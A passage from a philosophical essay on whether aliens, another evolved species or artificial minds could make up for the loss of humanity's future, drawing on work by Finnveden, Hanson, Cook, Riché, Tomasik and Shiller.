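A successor might still not survive for long. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), David Klotz argues that nobody has shown that general intelligence helps a lineage survive. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years without it, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000. In mass extinctions, body size, diet and habitat have affected which animals survived, and there is no sign that intelligence helped. Klotz also cites a study that found a higher risk of extinction among larger-brained mammals, which have longer pregnancies and fewer young. And he thinks that a species able to reshape the world is also able to destroy itself, for example with nuclear weapons.

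If Klotz is right, animal lineages may often die out before they reach human-level intelligence, and those that reach it may not last. But the comparison with horseshoe crabs is uneven because it sets a whole group of species against a single one. Mammals as a group have also lasted a very long time. The danger to large-brained mammals today comes largely from hunting and habitat loss, which would mostly stop if people were gone. Klotz also reports that birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates, and he concedes that no earlier species was intelligent enough to foresee or deflect an asteroid.

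His argument also affects the comparison with humanity less than it seems to. If intelligence tends to destroy the species that have it, humanity and its successor would both probably have short futures, so the successor could still make up for the same fraction of the future humanity lost.

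## Whether aliens would use the space humanity would have used

Most of humanity's future could lie on other worlds if people survive and learn to travel between the stars. If humanity goes extinct, aliens might take its place by settling those worlds. A species that stayed on Earth would have roughly a billion years before the planet became too hot for it, whereas many small stars will shine for trillions of years. Aliens could therefore make up for far more of the loss than a species confined to Earth could, if they exist and travel between the stars.

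### Which space counts as a replacement

Suppose a surviving humanity would send ships to three galaxies, A, B and C. Aliens will have settled A long before the ships arrive. B will still be empty, but aliens would reach it a billion years later. No aliens will ever reach C. Humanity would therefore settle B and C. If humanity dies out, aliens will still have A and will also settle B, but C will stay empty.

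Only B counts as a replacement, because aliens would have settled A anyway. The recovered share is half, or slightly less after allowing for the delay. It would still be half if aliens had already settled a thousand other galaxies like A.

Alien civilisations that never leave home would not use the space humanity would have used, however many there are. Whether others would use it depends on how common expanding civilisations are and whether they would reach our part of the universe soon enough. The universe's expansion is speeding up and carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so a civilisation that sets out late can settle less.

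### The empty sky

The main evidence on whether aliens would use the space is that nobody has seen any. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where they all were. An expanding civilisation would need around 10 million years to settle our galaxy, by most estimates. That is a tiny part of the galaxy's age, yet nobody seems to have settled our part of it. A survey of about 100,000 other galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight.

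Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that we should not be surprised to see no sign of aliens. People usually estimate the number of alien civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. Using a single best guess for each factor often gives a large number, which makes the lack of any sign of aliens seem paradoxical.

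Multiplying best guesses can make an empty galaxy seem far less likely than the uncertainty in those guesses warrants. In an invented example, the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But drawing each factor at random from its range gives an empty galaxy 21 per cent of the time, because a few low values make the product tiny.

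Sandberg and colleagues treat the rate at which life begins as uncertain by about 200 powers of ten. Before considering that we have found no sign of aliens, they put the chance that we are alone at 52 per cent for the galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. Taking account only of a fruitless search of 1,000 stars raises these chances to 53 and 39 per cent. Using the fact that no civilisation has spread to our part of the galaxy raises them to as much as 99.6 and 85 per cent.

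Sandberg and colleagues chose the ranges behind these results by their own judgement, but the conclusion holds even if the ranges change a lot. When they set every factor except the origin of life to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was still 32 per cent, before taking any search for aliens into account.

If no aliens ever expand into the region that people could reach, they will make up for none of the loss from human extinction. But even if humanity is alone today, a civilisation that arises two billion years from now could still settle galaxies that people would have settled.

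The sky may also be less empty than it looks. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) considers machines that spread through space while giving off few signs that astronomers could detect. If expansion usually looks like that, seeing no aliens is weaker evidence that there are none. Like those in galaxy A, aliens who had settled much of the space within our reach undetected would reduce what humanity had to lose, but they would not replace it.

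### What our own existence suggests

Sandberg and colleagues draw no special conclusion from the fact that we exist, but some philosophers think we should. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour each possible world in proportion to the number of observers in our situation that it contains.

Suppose a coin toss decides how many people wake up in identical closed rooms, with one person for heads and 100 for tails. Someone who knows this wakes up in one of these rooms. According to the self-indication assumption, she should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails puts 100 times as many people in her situation.

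The self-indication assumption also changes the earlier example of the two galaxies, one with 900 million technological species and the other with only one. If only one of the galaxies is real, and an observer has no other evidence about which, the assumption gives odds of 900 million to one in favour of the crowded galaxy.

Under the main rival, the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if someone had picked us at random from the observers who actually exist in some group, such as all members of civilisations that have not yet expanded into space. For the person in the closed room, heads and tails remain equally likely, since somebody in her group wakes up in such a room either way. We should give a world more weight if a larger share of its observers in the group are in our situation, but not merely because it contains more observers.

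Nick Bostrom pointed out an awkward consequence of the self-indication assumption. If two theories of physics fit all the data, but one implies a trillion times as many observers, anyone who accepts the assumption should be almost certain of that theory without doing an experiment. Philosophers still disagree about which assumption is right, and estimates of alien replacement depend greatly on the choice.

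### Finnveden's estimate

In 2019 Lukas Finnveden combined the self-indication assumption with the fact that we see no aliens. In his simplest example, he assumes the observable universe contains about 10²² stars and compares three densities of civilisation. He also assumes the whole universe is so much larger than the part we can observe that exact copies of our civilisation exist somewhere at any of these densities.

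| One civilisation for every | Average number in the observable universe | Copies of us, relative to the lowest density | Would we see an empty sky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ stars | 1 trillion | 10²⁰ | Almost certainly not |
| 10²⁰ stars | 100 | 10¹⁰ | Quite possibly |
| 10³⁰ stars | 1 in 100 million | 1 | Almost certainly |

If the three densities were equally likely to begin with, the self-indication assumption makes the middle one 10 billion times as likely as the lowest, and it favours the highest even more. But with a trillion civilisations in the observable universe, at least one would almost certainly have reached our galaxy by now. Finnveden puts the chance that none had done so at less than one in 10 billion, which more than cancels the advantage of the extra copies. The middle density is therefore the most likely.

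His full calculation works in the same way. Let *f* be the fraction of Earth-like planets that produce a civilisation able and willing to spread between galaxies. Let *N* be the number of planets from which such a civilisation could already have reached us, which he estimates at about 17 million billion. In the range that matters, his starting assumptions treat every tenfold range of *f* as about equally likely, so the weight of each value is roughly proportional to

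*f* × exp(−*fN*)

The first factor represents the number of copies of us, and the second is the chance that no civilisation has reached us yet. The product is largest when *f* = 1/*N*. At that density, one civilisation on average would have reached us by now, and the chance that none has is 37 per cent. So the self-indication assumption favours civilisations that are about as common as they can be without making it very surprising that none has reached us.

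At that density, space fills up later. Civilisations that started too recently or too far away to have reached us keep spreading, and new ones keep appearing. Finnveden simulated this in a sphere 40 billion light years in radius, with civilisations travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light. At the median value of *f*, people would arrive first in only 0.5 per cent of the space they could reach. Averaged over all values of *f*, they would arrive first in about 5 per cent, because they would get far more in the less crowded universes. Out of every 100 units of reachable space:

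- 95 already belong to others when people arrive.
- About 3.5 go to people, but would go to others if people were gone.
- About 1.5 go to people and would otherwise stay empty.

With humanity, all 100 units of space are used, five by people and 95 by others. Without humanity, others use 98.5, so they replace people in only 3.5 of the five units. If aliens did as much good with their space as people would, the loss from extinction would be 1.5 units, or 30 per cent of humanity's five.

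These figures come from Finnveden's summary, where he writes that others would eventually reach "around 70 %" of humanity's five units. In his detailed results, the figure is 64 per cent, or 3.2 units, and he uses that in his later calculations. The 70 per cent seems to be a loose rounding.

The speed of travel makes little difference if ships can keep regaining their speed on the way. Faster ships could have reached us from more planets, so *f* must be smaller to explain the empty sky, but each civilisation would also spread further. Timing matters more, because other civilisations would use 49 per cent of humanity's space if habitable planets and civilisations tend to appear early, and 81 per cent if they tend to appear late.

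### Hanson's fast-expanding civilisations

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues also conclude that the universe is crowded, but they start from how early humanity seems to have appeared. If evolution must pass through *n* hard steps to produce a civilisation, the chance that a planet completes them rises with the *n*th power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth is a million times as likely to produce one. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last about 2,000 times as long. If their planets are habitable, nearly all civilisations should arise in the distant future.

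Hanson and colleagues offer an explanation for why humanity appeared early in the universe's history. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the space it controls and lasts unless another displaces it. Once grabby civilisations have filled the universe, no new civilisation can begin in a universe that looks empty, so a civilisation that sees no others, like ours, must have begun before then.

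The model needs three numbers:

- **How often grabby civilisations begin.** Hanson and colleagues estimate this by treating today's date as a typical one for a civilisation that is about to become grabby.
- **How their birth rate rises with time.** This depends on the number of hard steps, which they estimate from the Earth's history. Their middle value for the power of time is six.
- **How fast they expand.** If they were slow, we would probably see some of them as large patches in the sky. If they travel at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, so few observers ever see them coming.

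Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In this model, a civilisation stops spreading only where it meets another. If people never left Earth, neighbouring civilisations would spread through the space humanity would have used until they met one another. They would then use nearly all of it, apart from any loss caused by delay.

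### What Cook's version adds

In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), Tristan Cook starts with a range of possible values for each of eight unknowns, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the speed of expansion and the longest time any planet stays habitable. Cook then updates these ranges using the date of our appearance, the age of the Earth and the fact that we see no alien civilisations, under several assumptions about what our existence shows. The table gives the resulting chance that no other expanding civilisation ever arises in a volume the size of the observable universe.

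| Assumption | If life seemed common at the start | Middle case | If life seemed rare at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Self-sampling, among civilisations that have not yet expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |

The self-indication assumption makes other expanding civilisations nearly certain, whichever starting point one chooses. The self-sampling assumption makes it likely that there are none. The second result is surprising because Hanson and colleagues, according to Cook, rely on self-sampling.

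The disagreement is mostly about small, long-lived stars. If their planets cannot support advanced life, most civilisations will arise around stars more like the Sun. Our date is then not especially early, and no deadline is needed to explain it. Hanson and colleagues doubt this explanation because it assumes that advanced life must develop in much the way it did on Earth. When Cook starts with broad, even ranges and assumes that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the chance that we are alone, calculated by self-sampling, falls to 59 per cent. So for someone who reasons by self-sampling, evidence about the planets of small stars could greatly change the estimate of how much aliens would make up for our extinction.

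### Riché's 84 and 64 per cent

In 2025 Maxime Riché used these models to estimate what share of the resources humanity would have used in space would be taken by others if humanity never spread there. His best guess for this recovered share, without allowing for delay, is 84 per cent, and his conservative estimate is 64 per cent.

The 64 per cent is Finnveden's own result. The 84 per cent comes from one of Cook's graphs, where Riché measured areas in pixels and concluded that about 16 per cent of humanity's space would stay empty without us. When he read the same graph by eye, he got about 18 per cent. Neither estimate required a new simulation, and both depend on counting our copies and on fast travel between galaxies, so they are not independent evidence that the recovered share is high.

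Both estimates weight each possible universe by its initial probability, the number of our copies in it and the amount of space each copy's civilisation would get. Two of Cook's illustrative universes show why space matters. In one, which the self-indication assumption strongly favours, about 7,000 expanding civilisations arise in a volume the size of the observable universe, and one from Earth would get about 0.1 per cent of the space it could ever affect. In the other, which matters greatly once space also counts, there are about 150 such civilisations, and one from Earth would get 31 per cent. Riché's estimate from Cook's results rises from 84 to 90 per cent if he counts copies but ignores the space each would get.

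### Why the result depends on decision theory

It may seem odd that the number of copies should matter, because the nearest exact copy of a person on Earth may be extremely far away, and neither can affect the other.

Suppose someone deciding whether to help prevent extinction has exact copies who face the same choice. According to causal decision theory, she should judge an act only by what it causes, so the copies are irrelevant. Under evidential decision theory, she should also consider what the act is evidence for, and her decision to help is evidence that her copies decide the same way. Anthropic decision theory, devised by the mathematician Stuart Armstrong, similarly implies that she should choose as if she were deciding for all of them.

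To see what difference this makes, suppose that two kinds of universe are equally likely, and that each has many regions too far apart to affect one another. All the numbers are invented.

| | Sparse universe | Crowded universe |
|---|---|---|
| Regions containing a copy of us | 1 | 1,000 |
| Space that each copy's civilisation would get | 100 units | 5 units |
| Part that others would take without it | None | All |

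In both calculations below, the sparse and crowded universes are equally likely. If only direct effects count, preventing extinction secures 100 units in the sparse universe and 5 in the crowded one. Others would have taken 5 of those 105 units, so the recovered share is about 5 per cent. If the copies' choices count too, preventing extinction still secures 100 units in the sparse universe but secures 5,000 in the crowded one, so the recovered share is 5,000 out of 5,100, or 98 per cent.

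Riché finds the same pattern. When he ignores the copies, the recovered share is at most 50 per cent using Cook's figures and at most 1 per cent using Finnveden's. The result then depends mostly on universes in which we are alone or nearly alone.

But a high recovered share does not require an unusual decision theory. Under the self-indication assumption, the copies already affect how likely each universe is. Finnveden notes that someone who holds the total view makes the same choices under this assumption as under anthropic decision theory. The recovered share is low only for people who both reject the self-indication assumption and count just the direct effects of their acts.

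A high figure means different things under the two approaches, though. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption believes that aliens probably will use most of the space humanity would have used. But a person who relies on anthropic decision theory may believe that we are probably alone and that nobody would take our place. She acts as if aliens would, because in a crowded universe far more copies of her are making the same choice. She can use the 84 per cent figure to decide what to do, but it overstates how much of the loss she should expect aliens to make up for.

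The result also depends on a person's moral theory. Using anthropic decision theory and the middle starting point, Cook finds that someone who wants the greatest total welfare should give only 0.2 per cent of the weight to universes in which we are alone, while someone who wants the highest average welfare should give them 89 per cent, because one civilisation among many has little effect on the average.

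All of this assumes that the universe is finite but large enough to contain exact copies of us. If it is infinite, there may be infinitely many copies at every density of civilisation, and simply counting them would no longer favour any density. Finnveden lists this as a major uncertainty and hopes that the calculations for finite universes will carry over.

### Guesswork about the inputs

Nobody has measured how often life begins or how often it leads to a civilisation that expands, so Finnveden and Cook had to choose the ranges themselves. With the self-indication assumption, the choice makes little difference. When Finnveden moved the centre of the starting range from life beginning once per planet to once per 10¹⁰⁰ planets, the median value of *f* fell only from 4.0 to 3.9 in 100 million billion. Without the copies, the choice of ranges matters much more, which is why Riché's upper limit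 is 50 per cent with one set of ranges and 1 per cent with the other.

A universe could contain many observers like us but few alien civilisations. This could happen if every planet just like Earth produced people but no other kind of planet produced a civilisation, and the self-indication assumption would not count against such a universe. Finnveden answers that, before we take our own existence into account, we have no reason to think that our path to civilisation is special. If paths like ours are common, others probably are too.

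### Whether anyone can travel that far

Travel between galaxies may be impossible. If so, civilisations could be common without any reaching us, and we could infer little about their number from the empty sky. They also could not take over the space that people leave unused, unless they lived in our galaxy and could travel between its stars.

Finnveden assumes that at least one civilisation in 10,000 eventually spreads between galaxies. This largely leaves out universes where such travel is impossible, because, he says, humanity has much less to gain or lose in them. But he also argues that if nobody can leave their own solar system, there could be so many more copies of us that these universes matter about as much as the others, which weakens his reason for leaving them out. If someone gives these universes a 30 per cent chance and accepts that they matter equally, the overall recovered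 share falls from 64 to about 45 per cent, because no alien would ever replace humanity in them.

The self-indication assumption makes failure to expand more likely too. It favours universes with many civilisations at our stage, and the sky can stay empty in such universes if most civilisations never spread. In Cook's example with 7,000 expanding civilisations, only about 2.5 per cent of civilisations like ours ever expand. A low chance of expanding reduces the future that humanity can expect, but it does not by itself reduce the fraction of that future that others would recover.

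### Delay and conflict

Aliens might also arrive too late to use everything that people would have used. Riché guesses that they could reach some places 40 billion years or more after people would have, and a star like the Sun lasts only about 10 billion years. His rough allowance for this lowers his best guess of the recovered share from 84 to 79 per cent. The reduction is small partly because he gives a 50 per cent chance that the most important resource will be loose gas, dark matter or dark energy, which would last much longer than Sun-like stars. Nobody yet knows how to get power from dark matter or dark energy. If civilisations depend on stars, Riché's figures imply a loss of about a fifth, which would reduce the recovered share to about 67 per cent.

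Another species from Earth could partly make up for this, since it might arrive sooner than the aliens. Riché thinks his estimates may be much too low because they leave out such a species. But if there were a 10 per cent chance that one would evolve and spread into space, his estimate of 84 per cent would rise only to about 86 per cent.

Conflict could also change the result. Cook considers a case in which all the civilisations in a region fight until one controls everything. Humanity could then expect to control less in a crowded universe, so crowded universes should have less influence on our decisions. If such fighting is likely enough, someone who wants the greatest total welfare should act as if no other expanding civilisations will ever exist within reach.

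### How much depends on the emptier universes

A reader of Finnveden's work who had written with Bostrom on the same theories accepted the general argument about how common civilisations are but doubted the exact numbers. He added that much or most of the value we can expect may still lie in universes where we hardly overlap with aliens.

By Finnveden's own figures, people would get 5 per cent of the reachable space on average, but only 0.5 per cent at the median density of civilisations, and less at higher densities. The more crowded half of the possibilities therefore provides at most a twentieth of the space humanity can expect, and the rest comes from universes emptier than the median. A small change in how likely the emptiest universes are could therefore greatly alter the share of humanity's space that aliens would use.

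In his reply, Finnveden said he had little confidence in the exact distribution of *f*. He was much more confident that aliens would occupy between 30 and 95 per cent of the space if we were absent. If they did as much good with it as people would, the loss from human extinction would be between 5 and 70 per cent of the value of humanity's future.

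## Whether a successor's future would be worth as much as ours

The size of the loss depends partly on the successor's relative value, *r* in the earlier formula. Aliens or another species from Earth could settle every planet that people would have settled and still make up for little of the loss if their lives there were miserable or barely worth living. Artificial minds are a separate case because people would have made them, whereas the other successors would have evolved, as we did.

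### What "as good" could mean

Suppose the descendants of crows build a civilisation. They live long, contented lives, mourn their dead and do brilliant science. They have no music and no romantic love, but they care intensely about the design of their nests. Would their future be as good as ours?

By the values most people hold now, the crows' future lacks something important. People might change their minds if they knew what it was like to be a crow and had plenty of time to think about it. They might decide that a well-made nest gives the crows everything that music gives us. Some futures may also be better than others whatever anyone thinks, in which case people and crows could both be wrong, even after reflection.

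In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz judge futures by what we would want after reflection. They acknowledge that people would reflect in different ways. One person might want to become much smarter and discuss philosophy for millions of years, while another might keep most of her moral intuitions and learn only the facts.

Moral realists think there is a moral standard independent of our opinions, and anti-realists deny it. If realists are right, and if intelligent beings tend to discover this standard as they discover facts about prime numbers, crows and people should come to want much the same things. In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), Riché quotes Finnveden's view that anti-realism gives us a reason to expect less of aliens, because other humans are more likely to share our values.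 Finnveden adds that different civilisations' goals may converge anyway, so he is unsure how strong this reason is.

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Brian Tomasik, whose main moral concern is to reduce suffering, doubts both parts of the realist's argument. He thinks that the simplest account of the world contains no moral truth, and that even if there were one, a superintelligence that knew it might not care. He points out that many brilliant people know how much farm animals suffer and still eat meat. An evolved species could also be that intelligent and remain indifferent to suffering.

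Realism and convergence can each be true without the other. If there is an independent standard but minds do not converge on it, people may be as far from it as the crows are. If there is no such standard, social species might still come to value similar things because they evolved under similar pressures, and we would then approve of what they did. Convergence could also make both futures worth less. If the civilisations that spread furthest are those that care most about spreading, humans and aliens may both end up pursuing little else. A successor's relative value would then be close to 1, but only because humanity's future would have been worth so little.

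Someone who cares directly about others getting what they would want on reflection can be pleased for the crows without caring about nests. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has this attitude. It is one reason he thinks a civilisation that collapsed and was rebuilt would recover most of its potential for good, though he was not discussing other species.

### Why civilisations may be alike

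Riché proposes the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, which is that a spacefaring civilisation descended from humans would produce about as much value per unit of resources, on average, as other spacefaring civilisations. He starts from the principle of mediocrity, the assumption that something is typical unless there is evidence otherwise. Nobody has ever seen another technological civilisation, so we have none to compare with ours. Riché also quotes MacAskill, who thinks one could reasonably expect alien civilisations to have similar value to ours.

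The principle works best if there is an independent standard. If a thousand pupils sit an exam, one who has no idea how well she did should expect an average mark. But if each pupil marks her own paper by her own idea of a good answer, they should all expect high marks. Similarly, every civilisation might prefer its own future to a typical alien one, even if none of them is unusual. Riché accepts that his hypothesis could fail for someone who cares only about her own precise values, if alien values vary much more than human ones and people succeed in putting theirs into practice.

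He also argues that only a few kinds of species may be able to build a spacefaring civilisation. They would have to share knowledge over many generations and organise large groups, which would be hard for animals that fought whenever they met. The processes that favoured kindness among our ancestors could work on other planets too. Parents who look after their young leave more descendants, and animals that return favours are more likely to get help again.

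Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that a new species able to settle space might be more peaceful than we are, since endless fighting would have held it back. Tomasik replied that such a species could instead keep order through authoritarian rule, or through strong loyalty to one's own group but not to outsiders.

His reply matters because a species can cooperate very well without being compassionate. People cooperate on an enormous scale to run factory farms. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that there are three or four farmed land animals alive for every person, and that 93 per cent of farmed animals live on factory farms. If only cooperative species can reach the stars, we can expect members of a successor species to treat one another tolerably well. We can infer much less about how they would treat beings too weak to offer anything in return, and such beings might greatly outnumber them.

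### Why they may differ

Tomasik, quoted by Riché, suggests that bonobos might have built a more compassionate civilisation than ours if they had taken our place, but that chimpanzees, and even more so killer whales, might have built a much less compassionate one. All three animals are social, so living in groups does not guarantee a particular level of kindness. Bonobos and chimpanzees are each other's closest relatives, which suggests that such differences can evolve fairly quickly.

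Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even the values we would hold after reflection probably depend partly on human culture or the structure of the human brain. If so, we should expect to agree more with our descendants than with another species. Several readers of a draft disagreed because they imagined that their values after reflection would not depend on anything specifically human.

A small difference in values can matter a great deal once a civilisation can deliberately shape its future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that minds designed for happiness might produce far more of it from the same resources than minds designed for other tasks. Suppose that ordinary life produces one unit of value per unit of resources and that lives designed to be as happy as possible produce 1,000. A civilisation that spends 1 per cent of its resources on such lives and the rest on ordinary life produces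 10.99 units per unit of resources, while one that spends 0.1 per cent on them produces 1.999. The second produces less than a fifth as much value, although both use 99.1 per cent of their resources in the same way.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that beings unlike us would probably want things we find neutral rather than things we hate, because there are so many things to want. Their relative value would then be closer to 0 than to a large negative number. But they could still do great harm as a side effect of getting what they want, just as people who wanted meat built factory farms where animals suffer.

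Early differences might also last. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses moments of lock-in, when values or distributions of power become effectively permanent. If a successor went through such a moment early, what it cared about then could shape everything it built afterwards.

Human ancestry would not guarantee human values either. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that our descendants' values might drift at random. The choice is between aliens and our remote descendants rather than people like us, so the argument from shared biology is weaker the more those descendants' values are likely to drift.

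### When human expansion is the lesser evil

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that someone who expects human expansion into space to do more harm than good could still have reason to regret human extinction, because another civilisation might expand instead. They imagine Ana, who thinks human expansion would be bad overall, and Chris, who thinks it would be good. Both expect another civilisation to produce less good for each unit of bad than humans would.

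Ana must then think the other civilisation would be bad too, so human extinction is worse than she thought when she assumed space would stay empty. Chris might think the other civilisation would be bad, which gives him more reason to prevent extinction than he thought, or merely less good than ours, which gives him less. The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which other civilisations produce half as much good for each unit of bad as humans would.

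| Who is judging | Civilisation | Good | Bad | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Human | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Ana | Another, on the same scale | 25 | 75 | −50 |
| Ana | Another, which mostly does things that are neither good nor bad | 5 | 15 | −10 |
| Chris | Human | 75 | 25 | +50 |
| Chris | Another, on the same scale | 60 | 40 | +20 |

The third row is difficult for the argument. The other civilisation has a worse ratio of good to bad than humans, but it does less harm because it creates so little that matters to Ana. She should think human extinction worse if this civilisation replaces us than if space stays empty, but still better than human expansion. Brauner and Grosse-Holz allow for such cases in their calculation.

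Even a much worse successor might not change Ana's mind, because it might never come. Ana would put *H*, the value of humanity's future, at −20 in the formula for the loss, *H* × (1 − *a* × *r*). For the second civilisation in the table, *r* is 2.5, which here means its future would be two and a half times as bad as ours. Extinction is a loss to her only if *a* × *r* is greater than 1, so *a*, the recovered share, must be more than 40 per cent. She would lose 22 units at Riché's best guess of 84 per cent, but gain 5 at 30 per cent, the bottom of Finnveden's range.

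Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude from their own rough guesses that pessimists like Ana should come to think preventing extinction considerably less bad, and optimists like Chris should come to think it moderately less good. Someone evenly divided between the two views should therefore become more favourable to preventing extinction. The calculation assumes that Ana and Chris would rank the possible futures in the same order, but someone who cares only about suffering might rank them differently.

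### Whether humans are more humane

Anthony DiGiovanni replied in 2021, in a passage that Riché quotes, that any argument about whether humans or aliens would be kinder is unlikely to be robust, because we have seen only one species that might settle space. In humanity's favour, he notes that people have extended their moral concern from their own tribe to other humans, and partly to animals. He weighs this against the growth of factory farming, the genocides of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and evidence that humans are unusually prone to planned aggression for a primate.

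DiGiovanni thinks other evolved beings might care about suffering as much as we do, if concern for everyone develops from cooperation and rational reflection. If that concern depends on particular cultures, they may not, though similar economic conditions might produce similar cultures elsewhere. He also points out that beings with very different values would create less of what we think good and less of what we think bad. He thinks the reduction in what we think bad may be small, because suffering is simpler to produce than the things many people value. He concludes that we should concentrate on improving future lives, if there are any, instead of trying to make extinction more or less likely.

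Tomasik thinks that humans are probably more empathetic than the average civilisation, but his reasons are weaker than they look. One is that we seem much more empathetic than most animals on Earth. But he admits that some likely causes of our empathy, such as parental care and trade, would probably be present in any technologically advanced species. His other reason is that we naturally agree with the morals of the society that brought us up, but this means we are judging those morals by standards we learned from them.

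A kinder civilisation could also cause more suffering. Tomasik suggests that our descendants would tend to create minds like their own, which would be more likely to feel pain as we understand it than the minds aliens would create. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he adds that humans and aliens might fight if both expanded.

He gives an example in which expansion into space has a value of −1 if aliens do it and −0.5 if human values control it, because it would then cause half as much suffering. Human expansion is then better than leaving space to others if the chance that aliens would come instead is more than 50 per cent. But human values might lose control to competition or to an artificial intelligence, and the expansion would then be as bad as the aliens'. If there is an even chance of that, human expansion has an average value of −0.75, and the chance of aliens must be more than 75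 per cent for it to be the better choice.

Elsewhere Tomasik puts the chance that aliens would settle our region at about 70 per cent at most. At 70 per cent, human expansion would be slightly worse in this example, at −0.75 against −0.70. If aliens would take 84 per cent of the resources, as Riché estimates, human expansion would be slightly better, at −0.75 against −0.84. Tomasik doesn't claim to know the inputs well enough to rely on such a narrow margin, and he remains unsure whether human expansion would be better or worse. He recommends that people who want to reduce suffering compromise with those who want to settle space, and help to make any expansion more humane.

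### Whether our influence makes the human future better

One objection to the similarity hypothesis came up in the Existential Choices Symposium, a written online discussion in March 2025 whose five invited participants included MacAskill. The objector argued that people have some control over what humans will do and none over what aliens will do, and that the best futures are much better than middling ones. The reply was that the hypothesis concerns how much value each kind of civilisation would produce on average, not how much of that value we could change.

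That answer seems right. A villager can vote for her own council but not for the next valley's. This gives her a reason to learn about the local candidates, but it doesn't show that her village will be better run, because people in the next valley can vote too. Similarly, aliens presumably have reformers of their own, so our ability to improve our own future doesn't show that it will be better than theirs.

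Influence over the future can affect the comparison if we know how people will use it. Suppose half of all civilisations have a strong reform movement and produce 1.2 units of good per unit of resources, while the rest produce 0.8, so an average alien civilisation produces 1. If we learned that humanity would have such a movement, we should expect 1.2 units from the human future, and an average successor's future would be worth only 1/1.2, or about 0.83, times as much as ours. Merely being able to start such a movement would not have this effect, because aliens can start one too.

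We may be able to influence the human future, and that is still a good reason to try to improve it, especially if the best outcomes are far better than ordinary ones. But a person can accept this and also believe that an average successor would do as well as humanity.

### Not knowing the relative value

Believing that a successor would be about as good as humanity is different from having no idea whether it would be better or worse. Suppose that a successor would take over everything at once, so that *a* is 1, and that humanity's future is worth 1,000 units. If we know that *r* is 1, the loss from extinction is zero. If *r* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9, its average is 1 and the expected loss is also zero. But the actual result will be either a loss of 900 units or a gain of 900, so anyone who predicts that the successor will be about as good as us will be wrong.

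Someone who goes only by the average will think the state of being extinct is equally good in the two cases. A more cautious person may disagree, because extinction would be an irreversible gamble of almost the whole human future on an unknown successor. Learning about possible successors would also be worth much more in the uncertain case, because the answer could make a difference of 900 units either way.

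Because the value of humanity's future is uncertain too, the relative value of a successor's future should be its average value divided by humanity's, not the average of the ratio between them. Suppose that humanity and its successor are each equally likely to do one unit of good or ten, independently of each other. Each does 5.5 units on average, so the successor's relative value is 1. But the successor's result divided by humanity's could be 1, 10, 0.1 or 1, and these ratios average about 3. Dividing humanity's result by the successor's gives the same average, so averaging the ratios would make each seem about three times as good as the other.

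Riché argues that our great uncertainty about the future may shrink the differences we should expect between civilisations. This is reasonable if we are unsure whether a civilisation's ancestry affects its distant future at all. But uncertainty about how good or bad that future could be has the opposite effect, because it makes weak evidence matter more. If *r* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9, the expected loss is zero. If we then found some evidence that successors tend to be worse, and the chance of 0.1 rose to 60 per cent, the average would fall to 0.82 and the expected loss would rise to 180 units. If the two possible values were 0.9 and 1.1, the same change would raise the loss to only 20 units.

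## Replacement of humanity by artificial minds

Unlike the other possible successors, an artificial one would be our own work, so we would have some say in what it was like. But if we made it badly, it might itself cause our extinction. It might also do science, build cities and settle other planets without being conscious, whereas intelligent descendants of crows would almost certainly have experiences of some kind, since crows probably do.

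The timing also differs, because evolution might need hundreds of millions of years to produce another technological species, whereas machines could already be running everything when the last person died. They could then use nearly all the resources that people would have used, so how much of the loss they made up for would depend almost entirely on their value relative to people's.

### Shiller's argument for making room

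The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that this relative value could be so high that we should choose to be replaced. His argument has three premises:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out our defects.
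3. If a comparatively small sacrifice by us would make future generations much better off, we should make it, whoever those generations turn out to be.

Shiller mostly takes the first premise for granted, but he sketches a reason for it. Engineers can already copy some of what neurons do. If neurons control all our behaviour, a creature with enough artificial neurons, connected in the right way, should behave as we do. He admits that people could still debate whether such a creature would have experiences.

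The second premise depends on where our defects came from. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. So we grow old and ill, want things we cannot have, and treat one another cruelly. A designer starting afresh would not need to copy any of these defects.

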